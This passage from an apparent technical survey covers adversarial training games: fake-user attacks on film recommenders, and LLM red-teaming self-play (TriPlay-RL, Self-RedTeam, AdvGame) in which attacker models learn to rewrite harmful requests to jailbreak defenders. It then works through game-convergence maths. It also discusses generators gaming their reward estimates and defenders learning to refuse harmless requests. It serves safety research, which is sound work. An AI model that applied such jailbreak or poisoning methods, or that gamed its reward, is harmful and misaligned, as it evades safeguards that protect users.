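The test used two sets of film ratings, MovieLens-100K, with 943 users, and MovieLens-1M, with 6,040. The number of fake users was 1% of the real total, about 9 in the first set and 60 in the second. The table gives the percentage of real users whose top 50 recommendations included at least one of five promoted films. WRMF factorises the user-item matrix into two smaller ones, NCF is a neural network, and LightGCN is a graph neural network.

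| Attack | 100K, WRMF | 100K, NCF | 100K, LightGCN | 1M, WRMF | 1M, NCF | 1M, LightGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.06 | 47.99 | 38.13 | 9.70 | 9.25 | 10.08 |
| Popular items | 37.43 | 52.21 | 39.18 | 10.07 | 9.76 | 10.35 |
| TrialAttack | 39.02 | 59.98 | 39.92 | 10.84 | 10.88 | 11.15 |
| RevAdv | 41.67 | 61.28 | 41.81 | 11.68 | 11.09 | 12.06 |
| PAPU | 42.31 | 63.34 | 41.91 | 11.26 | 11.25 | 12.57 |
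| DADA | 44.53 | 66.23 | 42.86 | 14.07 | 13.15 | 14.07 |

"Popular items" is a simple attack whose fake users rate popular films together with the promoted ones. TrialAttack beat it in every column of the results table but lost to RevAdv and PAPU, which use gradients to optimise the fake ratings without training a generator. On MovieLens-100K with WRMF, TrialAttack's nine or so fake accounts got a promoted film recommended to about 28 more users, while PAPU's got it recommended to about 59 more.

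TrialAttack's discriminator should make the profiles harder for a platform to detect, but Li and colleagues did not test this. They found that TrialAttack was not the strongest attack on these datasets, but it remains unclear whether it balances strength and concealment better than the other attacks.

Three of TrialAttack's creators later worked on a defence that also has three learners. *Towards Robust Recommender Systems via Triple Cooperative Defense* (Wang, Lian and colleagues, 2022) trains three recommenders together. Whenever two of them predict the same rating for a film a user has not rated, the third trains on that prediction. The extra ratings are meant to dilute the influence of fake profiles without deleting real ones. The defence outperformed its baselines against five attacks, including one based on a GAN, but TrialAttack was not among them.

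### When the generator exploits the estimate

A generator that trains on an estimate of damage can raise the estimate without doing more damage. In SEBA, it might make frames look like those that usually precede a fall, although the agent's actions stay the same. An influence estimate can also be wrong because the formula above treats each fake user separately and assumes that the parameters move only slightly. Ten nearly identical profiles would get about ten times the estimated influence of one, even if the first three had already achieved most of the effect. Learned rewards for language-model attackers can likewise rise without the attacks doing more damage.

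SEBA can correct such errors because the critic trains again in every round on the generator's latest frames. If the agent keeps walking and collecting rewards, the critic's estimate for those frames rises, and the generator no longer benefits from producing them. Dynamic distillation corrects a surrogate classifier in the same way. SEBA's correction depends on real rewards reaching the critic. Huang and colleagues write that they mix real and imagined experience, but their pseudocode stores the real steps only when the world model is switched off. If the code did the same, the critic would train on the world model's predicted rewards and could learn that model's mistakes. If the world model was trained before the attack, its training data may also have included few falls, so it may predict poorly what happens after one.

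Errors in an influence estimate are harder to correct. The attacker can periodically retrain a surrogate recommender on the fake profiles and measure the actual change, which would expose the problem with the ten similar profiles. But the attacker cannot retrain the real target, so they cannot see how it differs from the surrogate until the attack is under way. Approximation errors also appear to make attacks less effective. Li and colleagues attribute the weaker results of four gradient-based attacks to biased gradient estimates.

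These errors do not inflate the results above, because Huang and colleagues measured rewards in the real environment and Li and colleagues measured the recommendations of the attacked systems. An attack that worked only against its own estimator would have scored poorly. SEBA's ablations compare only the final rewards, so they do not show how often the generator produced such attacks during training. Comparing the critic's predictions with the actual rewards after each round would show how much of the generator's apparent progress was real.

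## TriPlay-RL: attacker, defender and evaluator as language models

The predictions of SEBA's critic can be checked against rewards from a real environment, but attacks on language models have no such measurement. Whether an answer is harmful is a matter of judgement, and in automated training that judgement usually comes from another model. In *TriPlay-RL*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) train that model too. To produce a safer defender, their system uses three language models: an attacker that rewrites harmful requests to get past safety training, a defender that answers them, and an evaluator that grades the answers. They posted the paper in January 2026 and published it in July at ACL, a computational linguistics conference.

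All three models learn, including the one under attack, as in the Three-Player GAN and Rob-GAN. But only the attacker and defender have opposing goals. The evaluator learns to agree with a panel of fixed models.

### How the roles match the earlier designs

In TriPlay-RL, the attacker is the attack generator, the defender is the target model, and the evaluator supplies the target-model feedback. A frozen language model takes the place of the similarity discriminator and checks whether each rewritten request keeps the meaning and goal of the original.

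AdvGAN's discriminator compares an altered image with real images in general, while the meaning check compares an altered request only with its original. The two can share hardly any words and still pass. The check also doesn't measure whether a real user would write such a request. The only pressure towards realistic requests is a small penalty for drifting from the starting model, which tends to keep the text readable.

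Without a check that the meaning is preserved, the attacker could earn the reward by replacing a difficult request with an easier one. Its success would then not be evidence about the original request. The same problem arises in AdvGAN if an image of a 3 turns into a convincing 8.

Text blocks gradients, much as rounding does in GraphAttacker, because a model cannot change a word by a tiny amount. Tan and colleagues therefore train all three models with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Each model writes several outputs for the same prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. If every output gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

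### The attacker's reward

With the notation slightly simplified, the attacker's reward for a rewritten request is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i R_i + R_{\text{sem}} - P_{\text{div}}$$

The first term is a weighted sum of the attacker's success against $n$ defenders, with weights $w_i$. The defenders are the current defender and two frozen outside models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GLM-4.6. $R_i$ depends on the grade of the $i$-th defender's answer, $R_{\text{sem}}$ is a bonus for passing the meaning check, and $P_{\text{div}}$ is a penalty for repetition. The paper gives no values for $R_i$ or $R_{\text{sem}}$, so readers cannot tell how much a successful attack counts relative to keeping the meaning.

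For the repetition penalty, Tan and colleagues keep a pool of earlier successful attacks and compare each new success with it in two ways. Self-BLEU measures how many short word sequences the new request shares with the pool. Cosine similarity compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Each similarity $x$ then goes through the function

$$y(x) = e^{kx} - 1, \qquad k = \ln(11/6) \approx 0.61$$

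Before weighting, the penalty is 0 for a similarity of 0, about 0.35 for 0.5 and 0.83 for 1. It rises faster at high similarities, so near-copies lose the most points. Self-BLEU has a weight of 2 and cosine similarity a weight of 4. If both scores run from 0 to 1, an exact copy loses $6 \times 5/6 = 5$ points.

The paper prints both similarities with a minus sign. An exact copy would then have $x = -1$ and $y \approx -0.45$, and subtracting the weighted total would give the attacker a bonus of about 2.7 instead of a penalty. The minus signs are almost certainly a misprint. The paper's diversity score subtracts the average of the same two quantities from 1, and the reported scores all lie between 0 and 1, which is possible only if the similarities are positive.

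### The defender's reward and the evaluator's labels

The defender receives −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a plain refusal and 1 for an answer that is safe and helpful, such as one that steers the user towards something harmless. A reward for safety alone would make refusing everything the best strategy.

These rewards also determine how much risk the defender should take. If an attempt at a helpful answer is safe with probability $p$ and unsafe otherwise, its expected reward is $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$, so training favours the attempt over a refusal whenever $p$ is above one half. Someone deploying the model might consider a harmful answer much worse than an unnecessary refusal. With a reward of −3 for an unsafe answer, training would favour the attempt only when $p$ is above $3/4$.

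The evaluator assigns these three grades, which it learns from majority votes. Several existing safety models first label an answer safe or unsafe. A second group of models then judges its usefulness to give a final label of unsafe, refusal or helpful. The evaluator trains on all the requests and answers that accumulate during the game, so its training data includes new kinds of attack as they appear. SEBA's critic likewise retrains on the generator's latest frames.

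Tan and colleagues argue that fixed evaluators cannot reliably guide long-term safety training. But their own evaluator learns to copy a fixed panel. If the attacker finds requests whose answers the panel mislabels, the evaluator will learn the same mistakes. Training can only correct the evaluator where it disagrees with the panel, just as dynamic distillation only brings a surrogate closer to its target.

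### The training order

All three models start as copies of the same Qwen3 model, with 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters. The starting data are 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public set of safety tests, each in nine variants. Every round has three phases:

1. The attacker trains for 200 steps, with the defender and the evaluator fixed.
2. The defender trains for 50 steps on requests from the newest attacker.
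3. The evaluator trains for 50 steps on the collected requests and answers.

The attacker gets four times as many steps as the defender. Tan and colleagues did not test other ratios, and they acknowledge that they cannot control how fast each model improves. One model could outpace the others and destabilise the training.

### How much each model improved

To test the attacker, Tan and colleagues had successive versions of it rewrite the same 1,125 requests and used GPT-5.2 to judge the answers. The table shows the 14-billion-parameter attacker's success rate, in per cent, before training and after 16 rounds.

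| Model under attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 21.84 | 67.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 13 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 60 | 90 |

None of these models was among the attacker's training targets, so the attacks transferred, though these models are related to those targets. As their names indicate, the first two belong to the same Qwen3 family as the defender, and the third derives from Llama 3.1, like one of the outside training targets.

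After ten rounds, the attack success rate against the 14-billion-parameter defender had fallen on public benchmarks, from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench 2024 and from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailBreakBench. The smaller defenders also improved, with some fluctuation between rounds.

Safety training can make a model worse at other tasks, so Tan and colleagues also tested performance in programming (LiveCodeBench), science questions (GPQA), competition mathematics (AIME 2025) and instruction following (IFEval).

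| Test | Qwen3-4B | 4B defender | Qwen3-8B | 8B defender | Qwen3-14B | 14B defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 48.28 | 47.81 | 49.71 | 51.00 | 55.87 | 56.15 |
| GPQA | 54.73 | 55.02 | 61.27 | 62.72 | 64.33 | 64.93 |
| AIME 2025 | 67.40 | 65.21 | 68.12 | 70.73 | 71.67 | 71.56 |
| IFEval | 82.62 | 83.16 | 85.28 | 84.80 | 86.70 | 85.72 |

Seven of the twelve scores rose and five fell, none by more than three points, so the training did little harm to these abilities. Tan and colleagues suggest that the reward for helpful answers explains this. However, none of the four tests measures whether the defender now refuses harmless requests that look harmful. This is a risk because every request in its training derives from a harmful one.

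The evaluator's accuracy rose from 48.2% to 56.2% at 4 billion parameters, from 54.9% to 64.3% at 8 billion and from 97.0% to 98.2% at 14 billion. The paper doesn't explain the large gap between the two bigger models. The test set was relatively easy because it left out the borderline answers on which an evaluator is most likely to go wrong. Tan and colleagues had a model write an unsafe answer, a refusal and a helpful answer to each request, and kept only examples where a second labelling agreed with the intended type.

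Even on this test, the trained 8B evaluator mislabelled more than a third of the answers, yet the defender trained on its grades became safer. Perhaps the evaluator mostly confused refusals with helpful answers, which would distort the reward less than failing to flag unsafe ones. The paper does not break the errors down by type.

Tan and colleagues tested the attacker against outside models and the defender on fixed benchmarks. They do not report how often the final attacker beats the final defender, so the results show that both improved but not which was ahead.

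### What happens when the defender stops learning

Tan and colleagues also trained attackers without the repetition penalty, without the game, or without both. Without the game, only the attacker learned. The diversity score below would be 0 if all of an attacker's outputs were identical. Success rates are in per cent.

| Version | Diversity | Success on Nemotron | Success on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
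|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.588 | 85.4 | 6.6 |
| No repetition penalty | 0.514 | 90.9 | 6.0 |
| No game | 0.156 | 95.1 | 2.8 |
| Neither | 0.004 | 98.2 | 0.2 |

The attacker with neither wrote almost the same thing every time. That was enough to beat the weak Nemotron model, but it hardly ever worked on Llama. Apparently, the attacker had found one weakness in the frozen defender, and training gave it no incentive to find another.

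The game increased diversity far more than the repetition penalty did, though the penalty still raised the score from 0.004 to 0.156 without the game. The ablation cannot isolate the defender's contribution to the game's effect, because removing the game also froze the evaluator. Tan and colleagues describe the full system's success on both models as high, which is hard to reconcile with 6.6% on Llama, one of the attacker's own training targets.

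In a separate test, an attacker trained against several defenders did better after four rounds than one trained against a single defender. This held for all three test models.

### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

Tan and colleagues leave open whether a single model could play all three of their roles. Self-RedTeam, which first appeared in June 2025, already used a single model for two. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the model writes the attack and then answers it, following different instructions in each role. Its reasoning before each turn is hidden from the opposing role. A frozen classifier, WildGuard, determines which role wins.

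The attacker rewrites both harmful and harmless requests. It wins if the defender answers a harmful request harmfully or refuses a harmless one, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. A defender that refused everything would therefore lose often. TriPlay-RL lacks this safeguard against refusing everything. The attacker also gets a bonus if the rewritten request stays in the same category, harmful or harmless. This check is looser than TriPlay-RL's because a request can change subject completely and still pass.

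#### The equilibrium theorem

Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about an idealised version of the game. A reward $r$ is −1 for an unsafe answer and at least 0 for a safe one, with exactly 0 for a plain refusal. The attacker's policy $\pi_A$ tries to lower the reward, and the defender's policy $\pi_D$ tries to raise it:

$$\min_{\pi_A} \max_{\pi_D} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(y_A, y_D)\big]$$

Here $y_A$ is the request and $y_D$ the answer. The theorem states that at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers every possible request safely.

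The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the defender gave an unsafe answer to some request at equilibrium. The attacker could then send that request every time and bring the average reward down to −1. At equilibrium the attacker cannot improve on its current policy, so the average must already be −1. But the defender could raise it to at least 0 by refusing everything, so the game was not at equilibrium.

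The theorem does not guarantee that the defender is useful, because a defender that refuses every request also satisfies its conclusion. "Safe" means safe according to the reward model, which can be wrong. Liu and colleagues also state that the theorem describes an equilibrium but does not guarantee that training reaches one.

The proof also assumes that the defender can switch to refusing everything while the attacker stays the same. In Self-RedTeam, both roles use the same weights, so an update that changes one role can change the other. The separate instructions may let the model change one role's behavior without changing the other's, but the proof doesn't address this.

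#### What the learning attacker adds

Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker against a fixed defender, and its attacks became less varied, as in TriPlay-RL's ablation. One strategy accounted for 86.3% of its attacks, whereas no strategy exceeded 30% in self-play. By a measure that discounts rarely used strategies, the fixed-defender attacker had 1.9 effective strategies and the self-play attacker had 4.6. The fixed-defender attacker also kept fewer of its requests in their original category, so some of its apparent success came from changing the task.

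TriPlay-RL also tests the opposite case, a defender trained only on a fixed set of requests. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Training for both versions also included ordinary conversations to preserve their general quality.

| Test | Original model | Fixed requests | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest, adversarial | 16.9 | 12.2 | 8.0 |
| WildJailbreak, adversarial | 74.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 |
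| HarmBench, adversarial | 13.1 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| DAN | 21.7 | 10.4 | 10.6 |

The learning attacker made the defender safer on three of these tests and made no real difference on the fourth. Much of the improvement over the original model came from training on fixed requests. After self-play, X-Teaming, an automated attack that adapts over a conversation, still succeeded against the defender 66% of the time, compared with 76% against the original model.

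*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (January 2026) has a similar design, and one model again plays both roles. An external language model scores each answer from 1 for a safe refusal or redirection to 5 for full compliance with a harmful request, and the two roles receive opposite rewards.

### AdvGame: two separate models

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) object to using one model as both attacker and defender. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks on instruction is necessarily unsafe as a defender. Their system, AdvGame (December 2025), trains two separate models simultaneously rather than in alternating phases.

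AdvGame also avoids exactly opposed rewards, because an attacker that won whenever the defender did badly could succeed by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither helpful nor safe. Instead, AdvGame gives the attacker the defender's goal for the other type of request, so neither player benefits from gibberish. The defender should steer harmful requests towards safe information and comply with harmless ones. The attacker's goal is to make the defender comply with harmful requests and steer away from harmless ones.

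A frozen language model acts as the judge. It first checks whether a rewritten request keeps the original meaning, and a request that fails can never beat one that passes. The judge then compares two outputs and picks the better one, because Paulus and colleagues consider such comparisons more reliable than numerical scores. In the main version, the defender learns from each comparison through the loss

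$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \, [h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the rewritten request, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other one. $\pi$ is the defender's probability of writing an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen starting model's, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. At the start the two models are identical, so the loss is 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, as in the experiments, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the other lowers the loss to 0.63. The attacker uses the same formula to compare two rewritten requests.

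Paulus and colleagues also argue that their game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. For each request, the penalty for moving away from the starting model gives the defender a single best policy, whatever the attacker does, and the attacker then has a single best policy in response. The argument treats each policy as a table that lists a probability for every possible text, but a network's weights cannot set all those probabilities freely. It also lets the defender's best policy depend on the original request, but the actual defender sees only the rewritten one.

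#### Which parts of AdvGame matter most

The table compares attack success rates, in per cent, for versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The GRPO version of AdvGame keeps the two separate models but trains them on numerical scores, which makes it the closest to Self-RedTeam. The last three rows each change one part of the full system.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
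| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame with GRPO | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Attacker does not learn to attack | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Judge gives scores, not comparisons | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| No averaging of recent weights | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

AdvGame's defender was much safer than Self-RedTeam's, but the comparison does not show that separate models are the reason, because AdvGame also used a different training method and a much larger judge, with 32 billion parameters against WildGuard's 7 billion. The judge used in the final test can also affect the results. Liu and colleagues found that Self-RedTeam reduced attack success on DAN from 39.0% to 22.2%, while Paulus and colleagues, using GPT-4o as the judge, found no reduction for the same model.

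Safer models sometimes refused harmless requests more often. In a test of harmless requests that look harmful, the AdvGame version of Llama-3.1-8B complied with 69.9%, compared with 98.8% for the original model and 72.8% for Self-RedTeam. But on a second such test, AdvGame scored higher than both.

Paulus and colleagues also tested the trained attacker against its own defender, a test missing from TriPlay-RL. With ten attempts per request, the attacker succeeded on 11.3% of HarmBench requests against this defender and 55.6% against the original Qwen model. By the end of training, the defender was therefore much stronger than the attacker.

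The ablation also measures how much the defender gains from an attacker that learns. When the attacker learned only to produce correctly formatted requests, attack success rose from 8.5% to 16.6% on WildJailbreak but barely changed on HarmBench. Switching the judge from comparisons to scores weakened the defender more on all three tests, as did removing the averaged copies of the two models, which generate the training examples and smooth out sudden changes. In AdvGame, the form of the feedback and the stability of training mattered more than whether the attacker improved.

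## Does the alternating training converge?

Alternating training converges if the players' parameters settle to fixed values. Ideally, these values form a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only its own parameters. Whether the players can reach one depends on which of them learn and what each learns to do. The last column of the table names any player that learns to resist attacks.

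| System | Learners | Update order | Trained to resist attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGAN, white-box | Generator, discriminator | The two alternate | None |
| AdvGAN, dynamic distillation | Generator, discriminator, surrogate | Generator and discriminator, then surrogate | None |
| GraphAttacker | Generator, two discriminators | Similarity discriminator, generator, then attack discriminator and generator in turn | None |
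| Three-Player GAN | Discriminator, generator, classifier | One update each, in that order | Classifier |
| Rob-GAN | Generator, classifying discriminator | The two alternate | Discriminator |
| AI-GAN | Generator, classifying discriminator, sometimes a surrogate | Generator, then discriminator | Discriminator |
| Adversary critic | Critic, classifier | The two alternate | Classifier |
| Adversarial Example Games | Generator, representative classifier | The two train against each other | Classifier |
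| M3D | Generator, two surrogates | Generator, then both surrogates | None |
| AT-GAN, attack stage | Attack generator | No alternation | None |
| SEBA | Generator, discriminator, critic | Critic for 5,000 steps, then the other two for 5,000 | None |
| TrialAttack | Generator, discriminator, influence module | All train together | None |
| TriPlay-RL | Attacker, defender, evaluator | 200, 50 and 50 steps, in that order | Defender |
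| Self-RedTeam | One model in two roles | Both roles share every update | The model, as defender |
| AdvGame | Attacker, defender | Both at once | Defender |

In seven of the fifteen rows, no model is trained to resist the attacks. If such a system has a similarity discriminator, the discriminator is usually the generator's only real opponent, and the target is a fixed function in the generator's loss. This case is simple enough that we can work out the equilibrium.

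### The optimum against a frozen target

For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs $p_{\text{data}} / (p_{\text{data}} + p_g)$, as Goodfellow and colleagues showed for ordinary GANs. Putting this output into the GAN loss gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}\left[\log \frac{p_{\text{data}}}{p_{\text{data}} + p_g}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{p_g}\left[\log \frac{p_g}{p_{\text{data}} + p_g}\right]$$

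Let $m = (p_{\text{data}} + p_g)/2$ be the average of the two distributions. The first fraction is then half of $p_{\text{data}}/m$, and the second is half of $p_g/m$. Each half contributes $-\log 2$, and the rest is twice a quantity called the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$2\,\text{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}, p_g) - \log 4$$

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and $\log 2$, or about 0.69, when they do not overlap at all. An ordinary GAN's generator minimises only this divergence, so it is optimal when its distribution matches that of the real data. An attack generator minimises the attack loss plus $\alpha$ times the divergence, which moves the optimum away from that match.

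Suppose that 5% of real data fall in the region where a classifier makes mistakes, and that the generator puts a share $q$ of its output there. If the attack loss is the share of failed attacks, the generator minimises

$$(1 - q) + 2\alpha\,\text{JSD}$$

Within each region, the generator does best to copy the real data, so the divergence depends only on the shares 5% and $q$. Raising $q$ from 5% to 6% lowers the attack loss by 0.01 but adds only about $0.0005\alpha$ to the realism loss. Near a perfect copy, the cost of a small shift grows with its square, while the benefit grows in proportion to it. Some shift is therefore always worthwhile. The optimum satisfies

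$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} - \ln\frac{\bar{q}}{1-\bar{q}} = \frac{1}{\alpha}, \qquad \bar{q} = \frac{0.05 + q}{2}$$

The table gives the solution for three values of $\alpha$. The accuracy column is for a discriminator that judges equal numbers of real and generated items, one at a time. The last column gives the optimal share if no real data fall in the error region.

| Weight $\alpha$ | Optimal share $q$ | Discriminator's output in the error region | Discriminator's accuracy | Optimal share with no real data there |
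|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.6% | 0.40 | 51.3% | 0% |
| 1 | 52.0% | 0.09 | 73.5% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 86.1% | 0.05 | 90.5% | 84% |

A perfect discriminator therefore still detects the attacks at the optimum. With $\alpha = 5$ it does little better than chance on a single item, but over thousands of items it would detect that too many come from the error region. Reaching 98% attack success would require a weight of about 0.26, and the discriminator would then identify almost everything the generator produced.

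The last column is closer to AdvGAN's situation, because a typical adversarial change gives an image a pattern that no real image has. In that column, the generator does best not to attack at all if $\alpha$ is above $1/\ln 2$, about 1.44. These figures do not apply exactly to AdvGAN, since Xiao and colleagues trained with a least-squares GAN loss and a different attack loss, but the same two terms oppose each other there.

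Liu and Hsieh's argument for training Rob-GAN's classifier on generated images also relies on the ordinary GAN result, but Rob-GAN is not an ordinary GAN. Its generator is also trained to produce images that are easy to classify, which shifts its output towards such images just as an attack loss shifts it towards errors. Its discriminator receives real images only after PGD has altered them, so the generator learns to imitate altered images.

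### Why real discriminators miss the attacks

A perfect discriminator would have detected attacks that succeed as often as AdvGAN's, but a trained one learns from a limited number of images and gets only a few updates before the generator changes again. Its output also varies smoothly with its input. If the output changes by at most 2 per unit of change in the image, a perturbation of length 0.05 can change it by at most 0.1.

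The discriminator is also a neural network, so it can have its own adversarial examples. An attack generator could then fool the target and the discriminator with the same kind of small change, so a good score from the discriminator would be poor evidence of realism.

The perfect discriminator has a different fault, because it ignores how small a change is. Suppose every real item is 0 and every generated item is $\theta$. The two distributions do not overlap unless $\theta$ is exactly 0, so the divergence is $\log 2$ whether $\theta$ is 0.001 or 100. The generator's loss is therefore the same whether it makes an invisible change that no real image contains or replaces the image with noise. The loss is also flat, so the generator has no gradient to follow.

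AdvGAN's size penalty partly makes up for this because it measures distance directly. Another remedy is to use a GAN loss based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to move to become the other. In this example, that distance is $|\theta|$. According to Liu and Hsieh, GANs that use it are much more stable.

A limited discriminator can also help here, because it gives the generator a slope to follow. *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* (Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues, 2018) uses the same example with a linear discriminator that has a single weight $\varphi$. The game's payoff is then the product $\theta\varphi$, which one player tries to raise and the other to lower. But the two players can still chase each other in circles.

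### Circling around an equilibrium

A third player fits into this game easily. Let the generator control $\theta$, the discriminator $\varphi$ and the classifier $\psi$, with the payoff

$$\theta(\varphi + \psi)$$

The generator is trained to raise the payoff, and the other two players are trained to lower it. The game is at equilibrium when $\theta = 0$ and $\varphi + \psi = 0$, because no player can then gain by moving alone.

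Suppose all three start at 1 and take simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1. The slope for $\theta$ is $\varphi + \psi = 2$, so $\theta$ rises to 1.2. The slope for each of the others is $\theta = 1$, so both fall to 0.9. The squared distance from the origin rises from $1 + 1 + 1 = 3$ to $1.44 + 0.81 + 0.81 = 3.06$. It grows by 2% at every step, so the players spiral away from the equilibrium. Smaller steps only slow the spiral.

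The difference $\varphi - \psi$ never changes because both players always receive the same update. The parameters therefore move in a plane, as if the generator had one opponent.

With alternating steps, the generator moves first and the others respond to its new position. Starting again from 1, $\theta$ rises to 1.2, and $\varphi$ and $\psi$ then fall to 0.88. The squared distance now stays between about 2.99 and 3.44 however long training continues. The players circle a closed loop about once every 44 rounds, so they neither diverge nor converge.

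Negative momentum can stop the players from circling. An optimiser with momentum adds a fraction $\beta$ of the previous change to each new one. A positive $\beta$ keeps the parameters moving in the same direction, which helps with ordinary minimisation but pushes a circling game outwards. A negative $\beta$ damps the motion. With alternating steps and $\beta = -0.5$ for all three players, the squared distance in the example shrinks by about 0.6% a round, so after 1,000 rounds the distance is roughly a twentieth of its starting value.

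Gidel and colleagues compared simultaneous and alternating steps with positive, zero and negative momentum in the two-player version of this game. Only alternating steps with negative momentum converged. They also found that negative momentum helped train real GANs with the original generator loss, which gives weak feedback when the discriminator is confident.

The attack systems mostly use ordinary optimisers. Chen and colleagues trained all three GraphAttacker networks with Adam, which has built-in momentum, at a learning rate of 0.03. Vandenhende and colleagues also used Adam, with a momentum setting of 0.5 for their classifier. Neither paper studies how momentum affects the game.

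### How long each phase should last

In the toy game, a phase of $k$ steps acts like a single larger step, because a player's slope stays the same while its opponents are fixed. With a step size of 0.1, the three players still move in a loop if each phase lasts 14 steps. At 15 steps, they overshoot so far that their distance from the equilibrium roughly doubles every round.

Real networks differ from this example because their losses flatten out, so extra steps eventually stop mattering. The example still suggests that long phases are risky for players with opposing goals and safer for a player that only supplies an accurate signal. SEBA's critic only supplies a signal, so a long phase just brings its predictions closer to the attack's current effect.

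The same reasoning applies to TriPlay-RL's evaluator, but its attacker and defender have opposing goals and still train in separate phases. The attacker may therefore specialise against an outdated defender. AdvGame avoids this by training both models at once.

### Two coupled games or one game with three players

Christofferson and Yanez (2022), in *Three-Player Game Training Dynamics*, argue that the Three-Player GAN is two coupled two-player games, one between the generator and the discriminator and the other between the generator and the classifier. The discriminator and classifier do not appear in each other's losses. They model the game with the payoff $\theta(\varphi + \psi)$, and in their simulations this model converged only with alternating steps and negative momentum, as the two-player game does.

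GraphAttacker has a similar structure. Chen and colleagues note that its two discriminators influence each other only through the generator. But the toy payoff fits GraphAttacker less well, because the attack discriminator partly works with the generator.

The toy payoff also doesn't describe AdvGAN's dynamic distillation, in which the surrogate copies the target's mistakes instead of learning the true labels. If the surrogate became a perfect copy, the generator would again be training against the frozen target, and any equilibrium would be the same as in AdvGAN's white-box form. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023), a theoretical paper on adversarial training, nevertheless treats dynamic distillation as a game between the generator and the classifier it attacks, and links AdvGAN's success to its own theory of that game.

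Christofferson and Yanez also study a game in which each player's slope depends on both of the others. Its payoff is the product

$$\theta \varphi \psi$$

with $\theta$ again trying to raise it and the other two trying to lower it. When all players had the same momentum, the simulations did not reach the origin. Usually two players ended at 0 and the third stopped somewhere else. With simultaneous steps the stranded player was the maximiser, and with alternating steps it depended on the order of the updates.

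A short calculation reproduces this. If all three start at 1 and take very small simultaneous steps, $\theta^2 + \varphi^2$ stays at 2 while $\varphi$ and $\psi$ shrink towards 0, so the players approach $(1.41, 0, 0)$. But the outcome depends on the starting values. If $\psi$ starts at 0.9 instead of 1, it becomes negative and the players cycle.

Points like $(1.41, 0, 0)$ are Nash equilibria by the usual definition, although Christofferson and Yanez describe them as equilibria that are bad for one player and not Nash. When two of the three numbers are 0, every player's slope is 0, so no player can gain by moving alone. The payoff is 0, as it is at the origin, so the player whose parameter is not 0 is badly off only if the goal is for every parameter to reach 0.

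Having three players also allows a new update order, which Christofferson and Yanez call maximiser-first. The maximiser moves, and then both minimisers respond at the same time. They compared it with the other two orders in 24,000 simulated games of 100,000 rounds each, trying 20 momentum values for each player. Games with maximiser-first updates ended close to the origin for more combinations of momentum values, particularly when the maximiser's momentum was negative.

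In these toy games, each player has one parameter, the payoff has no curvature in any player's own parameter, and there are no random batches of data. Christofferson and Yanez give no proofs for the three-player results. They also built an actual three-player GAN, SquidGAN, and used it to generate points from six clusters, but its generator tries to help the classifier, so the test provides little evidence about attacks. Maximiser-first updates might be worth trying in a system like the Three-Player GAN, but these experiments don't show that they would work there.

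### Conditions for local convergence

The toy games circle because nothing pulls a player back towards the equilibrium. Gidel and colleagues also consider games that add such a pull. With two players and one parameter each, the payoff is

$$a\theta^2 + (1-a)\theta\varphi - a\varphi^2$$

where $\theta$ now minimises and $\varphi$ maximises. The squared terms penalise each player for moving away from 0, and $a$ sets their strength. With $a = 0$ and simultaneous steps of 0.1, the squared distance from the equilibrium grows by 1% a step. With $a = 0.1$ it shrinks by about 3%. A fairly weak pull can therefore be enough to stop the circling.

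In general, the motion near a point where all the gradients are zero depends on the eigenvalues of the Jacobian, a matrix that records how each player's gradient changes when any parameter changes. Here the eigenvalues are $2a \pm (1-a)i$. The real part measures the pull towards the point, and the imaginary part measures the rotation around it. If all the real parts are positive, training converges from nearby as long as the steps are small enough. A large imaginary part requires very small steps, which makes training slow.

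Some attack systems include terms that add a pull of this kind, for example AdvGame's penalty for moving away from the starting model. Xiao and colleagues say that AdvGAN's size penalty can also stabilise training. However, the hinge form of this penalty has no effect when the change is smaller than the bound $c$, so it can steady the generator only when the change would otherwise exceed $c$.

Separate learning rates can also stabilise training. Christofferson and Yanez summarise a 2017 method by Heusel and colleagues that gives the discriminator and the generator different rates, along with a proof that it converges to a local Nash equilibrium. If one player learns much faster, it stays close to its best response, so the slower player has a nearly steady problem to solve. This doesn't help in the toy game with payoff $\theta(\varphi + \psi)$, where there is no best response because a player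 can always gain by moving further, and different rates stretch the spiral without making it converge.

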